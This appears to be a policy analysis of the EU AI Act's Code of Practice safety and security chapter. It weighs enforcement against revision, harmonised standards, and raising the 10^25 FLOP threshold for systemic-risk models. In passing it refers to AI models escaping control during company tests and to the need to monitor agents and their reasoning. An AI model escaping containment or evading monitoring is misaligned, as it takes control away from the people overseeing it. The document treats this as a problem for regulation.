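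The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts, opens proceedings and gives a company access to the case file. Officials had fewer options when Mythos appeared. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, reported that Anthropic had offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to the model. Virkkunen said at the time that requests for information, and access where necessary, would become mandatory in August.

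Reviewers of the Code could use the totals in the replies to see how many incidents the current definition of "serious" leaves out. The descriptions of new safeguards would show whether two leading companies had independently adopted the same practice. If they had, the drafters could write it into a measure without asking for anything untried. The answers about monitoring could show whether the Code needs a rule on readable reasoning.

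But companies write such replies with legal advice and a possible fine in mind, so they may describe their changes more favourably than an engineer would. The replies also contain confidential details that the Office can't simply hand to the independent experts and competitors who would help to draft a new version. It could publish combined figures for all signatories, such as the number of escapes and the usual delay before a company noticed one. Figures from two companies wouldn't be enough, because readers could work out each company's figures and because other companies may have different problems. The Office should ask every provider of a systemic-risk model the same questions before the review due in 2027.

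### Enforce the text or revise it

Commission officials have consistently said that the existing rules are adequate. In August, Virkkunen told the Finnish broadcaster Yle that losing control of AI was among the most serious security risks and that the Act already took it into account (Cakirtekin, 2026). When reporters asked about proposals by Anthropic's chief executive to slow frontier model development, a Commission spokesperson replied that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards (Soares).

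Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who led its negotiations on the Act, agrees that the legal powers exist. He told Soares that the AI Office lacked the political backing, resources and expertise to use them immediately. He also wanted clearer rules to discourage irresponsible conduct, which he connected with enforcement and fines, but he did not ask for a new Code. His concern about resources has some support. The headline figure in Pisonero Hernández's article is 40 safety staff, while the chairs who wrote the chapter had asked for 100.

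The November open letter takes a similar position from outside government. Its signatories want the Commission to follow its information requests with every available step, from model evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also want checks on what companies declare about themselves, and they support an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which Canada has proposed. Their approach would make the 2025 text more effective without changing it. It also addresses a problem that a revision could easily leave untouched, since a stricter measure achieves little if nobody can check whether a company follows it.

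MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that leading developers, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, instead want industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of development. Companies that support this approach presumably think the present rules are insufficient or out of date. They have a strong practical argument, since they usually learn about a new capability before any regulator does. But the incidents happened in their own tests, under rules they had written themselves.

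None of these participants has explicitly called for a revision of the Code. Pandit's request for regulators to clarify the required safeguards comes closest, but the AI Office could meet it by issuing guidance. The clearest request for regular updates is still the chairs' statement of July 2025, which predates all the incidents. People who think the Code is too weak may fear that reopening it would give companies a chance to weaken it further.

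The Commission should respond to most of what happened in 2026 by enforcing the existing chapter before revising it. The chapter already required companies to consider cyberattacks and loss of control, assess models during development, and stop if the risks were unacceptable. If a company failed to do these things, a new version would only repeat the same commitments. Enforcing the chapter in a real case would also show the Commission whether the wording was clear enough.

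The argument for revision is strongest where a company could follow the text and still leave the problem unsolved. The best examples are monitoring agents before release and reporting escapes that cause no serious harm. Neither was urgent enough to justify the emergency update that the drafters once proposed, because the Commission could already question the companies directly. But the Office could start drafting provisions on both now and have them ready for the 2027 review.

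There is one legal reason to wait before adopting them. If the Office added a measure on monitoring agents during tests while still investigating OpenAI, the company could cite the addition as evidence that the 2025 text had never required such monitoring. The Office could reduce this risk by stating in the new version which measures clarify existing duties and which are new. For monitoring before release, it would probably have to admit that at least part of the duty was new.

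## Changes outside the Code: technical standards and the computing threshold

Two changes outside the Code could overtake the 2027 review. A technical standard could replace the Code as the usual way to show compliance, and a new computing threshold could change which companies the safety and security chapter applies to.

### The Code as a bridge to standards

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that the European Commission requests from the European standards bodies and later cites in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2) of the AI Act, providers may rely on a code of practice only "until a harmonised standard is published". A provider that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity for the duties the standard covers, which signatories to the Code do not get. According to the Commission's FAQ on standards, this presumption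 shifts the burden of proof to the authorities, who must show that the provider does not comply.

In the preamble to the European Commission's third draft of the Code, signatories recognised that it "may serve as a bridge until the adoption of a harmonised standard" and that updates might be needed for a gradual transition. The Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter* has no equivalent passage. Its fourth recital says only that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where those cover the chapter's provisions.

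### Why no standard is close

According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission had still not requested standards for general-purpose models. MLex's *EU’s wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air* reports that the Commission wants to test the Code first.

Waiting for experience with the Code before requesting standards is a sensible way to find out what a standard should contain, but it fits awkwardly with Article 40(2) of the Act, which requires the Commission to request standards "without undue delay". The article covers the duties of general-purpose model providers "as applicable", and the Commission presumably relies on those words. The approach is also circular, because Article 56(8) gives emerging standards as the main reason to adapt a code.

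The standards for high-risk AI systems show how long the process can take. The Commission requested them from CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, in May 2023. The two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced exceptional measures to have the key standards ready by the last quarter of 2026, including having a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

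CEN-CENELEC has adopted one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026) dates the adoption to 12 July 2026, and the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal in October. The standard gives high-risk providers a presumption of conformity with Article 17, as Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes, but it does not help providers of general-purpose models.

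EN 18286, the quality management standard, took almost three and a half years from request to citation. If the Commission requested a standard for general-purpose models in January 2027 and the work went at the same pace, companies could use the result in mid-2030. It could take longer, because standards bodies are familiar with quality management but there is no agreed method for measuring loss of control.

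In October 2026 the Commission proposed new rules that would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*. The rules would also let companies use interim results to support their claims of conformity. Parliament and the Council have yet to examine the proposal. Even if it is adopted, four years is still twice the maximum interval between reviews of the Code.

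International standards offer a partial shortcut because the European bodies can adopt them in full, but those standards may not fit the Act. According to the Commission's FAQ, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) helps organisations set up a system for managing AI, but its goals and definitions don't match those of the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission requested a separate European standard. The same could happen with any international standard on testing advanced models.

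Speed also reduces openness. Experts join the European standards committee on AI through their national standards bodies, and Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft the standards. On 27 November 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies work on AI (European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026)). Campaigners who complained that the Code's drafting was too fast or too friendly to industry may find a standards committee harder to follow.

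The Commission still has a good reason to request a standard now. Article 41 lets it write "common specifications" for the duties in Articles 53 and 55 if it has requested a standard and the standards bodies have refused, missed the deadline or delivered something unsuitable. Providers that depart from these specifications must justify their alternative. Without a request, the Commission does not have this fallback, and its power to issue common rules under Article 56(9) is in doubt.

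### The day a standard appears

Suppose that in 2030 CEN and CENELEC finish only one standard, on protecting model parameters from theft. A company that had signed the Code would immediately face three questions.

A signatory would first need to know when its reliance on the Code ended. "Published" could mean the day the standards bodies issue the text or the day the Commission cites it in the Official Journal. For EN 18286, about three months passed between adoption and citation. Under the first reading, a signatory could spend such a gap unable to rely on the Code and without the presumption of conformity, which can't be what the legislators wanted. The date of citation is the safer interpretation, and the Commission could confirm it in a sentence of guidance.

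If Article 55(2) is read literally, the standard would end the company's reliance on the Code's whole safety and security chapter, including the parts on evaluation and incident reporting that the standard did not cover. The presumption of conformity extends only to what the standard covers, so it makes sense for the standard to displace only the corresponding parts of the Code. The company would then use the standard for security and the Code for everything else.

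Finally, the company would have to decide what to do about its signature to the Code. The Act does not cancel a commitment when a standard appears, and standards, like the Code, are voluntary. A company could keep following Commitment 6, but it would probably have to present those measures as its own means of compliance. Most would switch to the standard for the stronger legal protection.

Switching from the Code to a standard could lower protection. The Code's benchmark is the state of the art, which rises without any amendment, while a standard tends to describe particular controls and stays the same until a committee amends it. In 2033, a company could follow a 2030 standard and still be presumed to comply, even if its competitors had adopted better defences. The authorities could rebut the presumption, but the burden of doing so would fall on them. A standard that required companies to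 review their defences against current threats would avoid much of this problem.

The standard would be most awkward to handle if it appeared during a revision of the Code. Drafters halfway through rewriting Commitment 6 could delete the commitment, refer to the standard, or finish a text that companies could no longer formally rely on. Referring to the standard is best, since signatories would keep one document that covers all their duties. The 2027 review could prepare for this by adding a clause under which following a cited standard fulfils the matching measures. Signatories would agree to the clause once, and the drafters wouldn't need to reopen the Code for each new standard. This would be the gradual transition foreseen in the third draft.

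### How many models are over the line

The threshold is the more urgent of the two changes because the number of models above it is already growing. The chairs of the safety and security chapter said in a July 2025 statement that they had "clearly and repeatedly" told the AI Office they were drafting for about 5 to 15 providers. They based this number on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which concerns capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Information from the AI Office in March had seemed to confirm that there would be few such providers.

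The chairs thought the Act's presumption at 10^25 floating-point operations might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models, but cited estimates that hundreds would exceed that threshold within a few years.

In the latest usable count, Epoch AI lists 33 publicly known models that it estimates were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and it could not rule out another 22. The newest models on the list date from about mid-2025, so the number in December 2026 is almost certainly higher. The count is also rough because many developers don't disclose their training compute. When Epoch inferred compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch does not count variants built on the same model separately.

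The 33 models come from twelve developers, which is still within the chairs' range. Their training compute varies widely. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 floating-point operations to train, about 40 times the estimate for Huawei's Pangu Ultra. A model from the oil company Aramco is just over the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25. Only five of the twelve developers (Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI) were signatories to the safety and security chapter in September 2026, although some of the others may not offer these models in the EU.

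In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. Crossing it is also no longer very expensive. Epoch places Claude 3.7 Sonnet at more than three times the threshold and cites comments from Anthropic that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

### Why the chapter would strain

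A company whose model crosses the computing threshold has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If it signs the chapter, it must confirm a complete Framework within four weeks of that notification, and at least two weeks before release. It must also run evaluations, write a Model Report, maintain a security programme and report incidents. Google can spread this work over many models and a large safety staff. A company with one model slightly above the threshold has to do much of the same work for a product that may be years behind Google's.

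The chapter gives such companies some relief. Its recitals allow simplified compliance for small and medium-sized enterprises and for small mid-caps, which are companies that have outgrown that category. But this relief depends on company size, so it wouldn't help a large bank or oil company with a mediocre model. The rules on safe reference models and on models weaker than a downloadable one are better targeted because they depend on what the model can do. However, they ease only the requirements for external evaluation and security.

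A larger group could also weaken the Code's idea of best practice, which depends on what the providers accept. Ten leading laboratories might well agree that companies should test cooperating agents for several weeks, but sixty providers, most of them with less money and less capable models, probably wouldn't.

The Office would also have trouble keeping up. If 15 providers each sent it an update on their most capable model every six months, it would receive 30 a year. Sixty providers would send 120, many of them about models that nobody considers frontier models. With around 40 safety staff, the Office might spread its attention across all the reports and have too little time for the few that need close review.

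These arguments support lighter duties for models far behind the frontier, and perhaps removing some of them from the category, but they don't show that such models are harmless. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen does not become safer when a competitor releases a better one, and its developer may have weaker safeguards. Critics of a higher threshold could fairly say that it would exempt from Article 55 the companies with the least experience of managing these risks.

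### Moving the threshold

The Commission can change the computing threshold without new legislation. Under Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It can also add benchmarks and indicators. The provision lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change. Cheaper hardware lets more companies reach 10^25 operations, which supports raising the threshold, but better algorithms make a model trained with 10^25 operations more capable than it would have been in 2023, which supports keeping the threshold or even lowering it.

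The Commission does not seem to have used this power. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note from February that listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the items set aside. According to Bertuzzi, the Commission had not committed to changing the threshold as of April, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. The July omnibus did not change Article 51. No delegated act on the threshold had been found by 4 December 2026.

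The obvious change is to raise the threshold to 10^26. Epoch gives compute figures for 25 of the 33 models it lists, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26. If the threshold had been raised in 2025, the presumption would not have covered OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a leading developer's largest model, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, although the Commission could have designated it individually.

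The relief wouldn't last long either. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, nearly as many as it had counted above 10^25 in mid-2025. Its median projection for 2030 is 235, with a range from 61 if investment stalls to 528 if it booms. Epoch concludes that regulators using such thresholds must either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time.

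A threshold tied to the largest training run would come closer to the chairs' idea. In Epoch's median projection, about 11 notable models in 2030 will have more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. But a company would need to know how much compute its competitors had used, which they often keep secret, and another company's model could move it into or out of the category. A better option is for the Commission to recalculate the threshold once a year and publish it several months before it applies. Companies would know the threshold when they planned a training run, and the category would stay roughly the same size.

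The chairs also suggested measures that don't require a new threshold. One was a quick and reliable way for providers to contest the presumption. The Act already allows this in exceptional cases, but a procedure designed for exceptions would struggle to handle dozens of requests. Another was for the Commission to publish enforcement priorities stating that the duties concern only risks specific to the frontier. That would be fast, but companies behind the frontier would still legally have the duties and would depend on the Commission keeping those priorities.

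### How the routes compare with a revision

| | Revision of the Code | Harmonised standard | Delegated act on the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it changes** | The measures | How a company can show compliance | Which models the Act presumes to pose systemic risk |
| **Speed** | About nine months of drafting for the first Code, perhaps two for a small change | Almost three and a half years for the first AI Act standard | Preparation, then three to six months in which Parliament or the Council can object |
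| **Consent** | Each signatory must sign | The standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it. No provider has to sign | None from providers |
| **Binding force** | Commits only those who sign | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Applies to every provider |

Only the delegated act binds companies such as Meta that have refused to sign the Code, and it may be nearly as quick to adopt as a modest revision of the Code. But it determines which companies have to assess systemic risk without specifying how. A new threshold would not require a company to monitor its agents during tests, and neither would a standard that is still far off.

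If the Commission raises the threshold before the Code is revised, the drafters can keep writing for a small group of leading developers. If it leaves the threshold unchanged, they will need lighter measures for models well behind the frontier and will have to persuade dozens of new providers to sign. To have a new threshold in force by 10 July 2027, two years after the Code came out, the Commission would have to adopt the delegated act by early April, or by early January if Parliament or the Council used the full six months.
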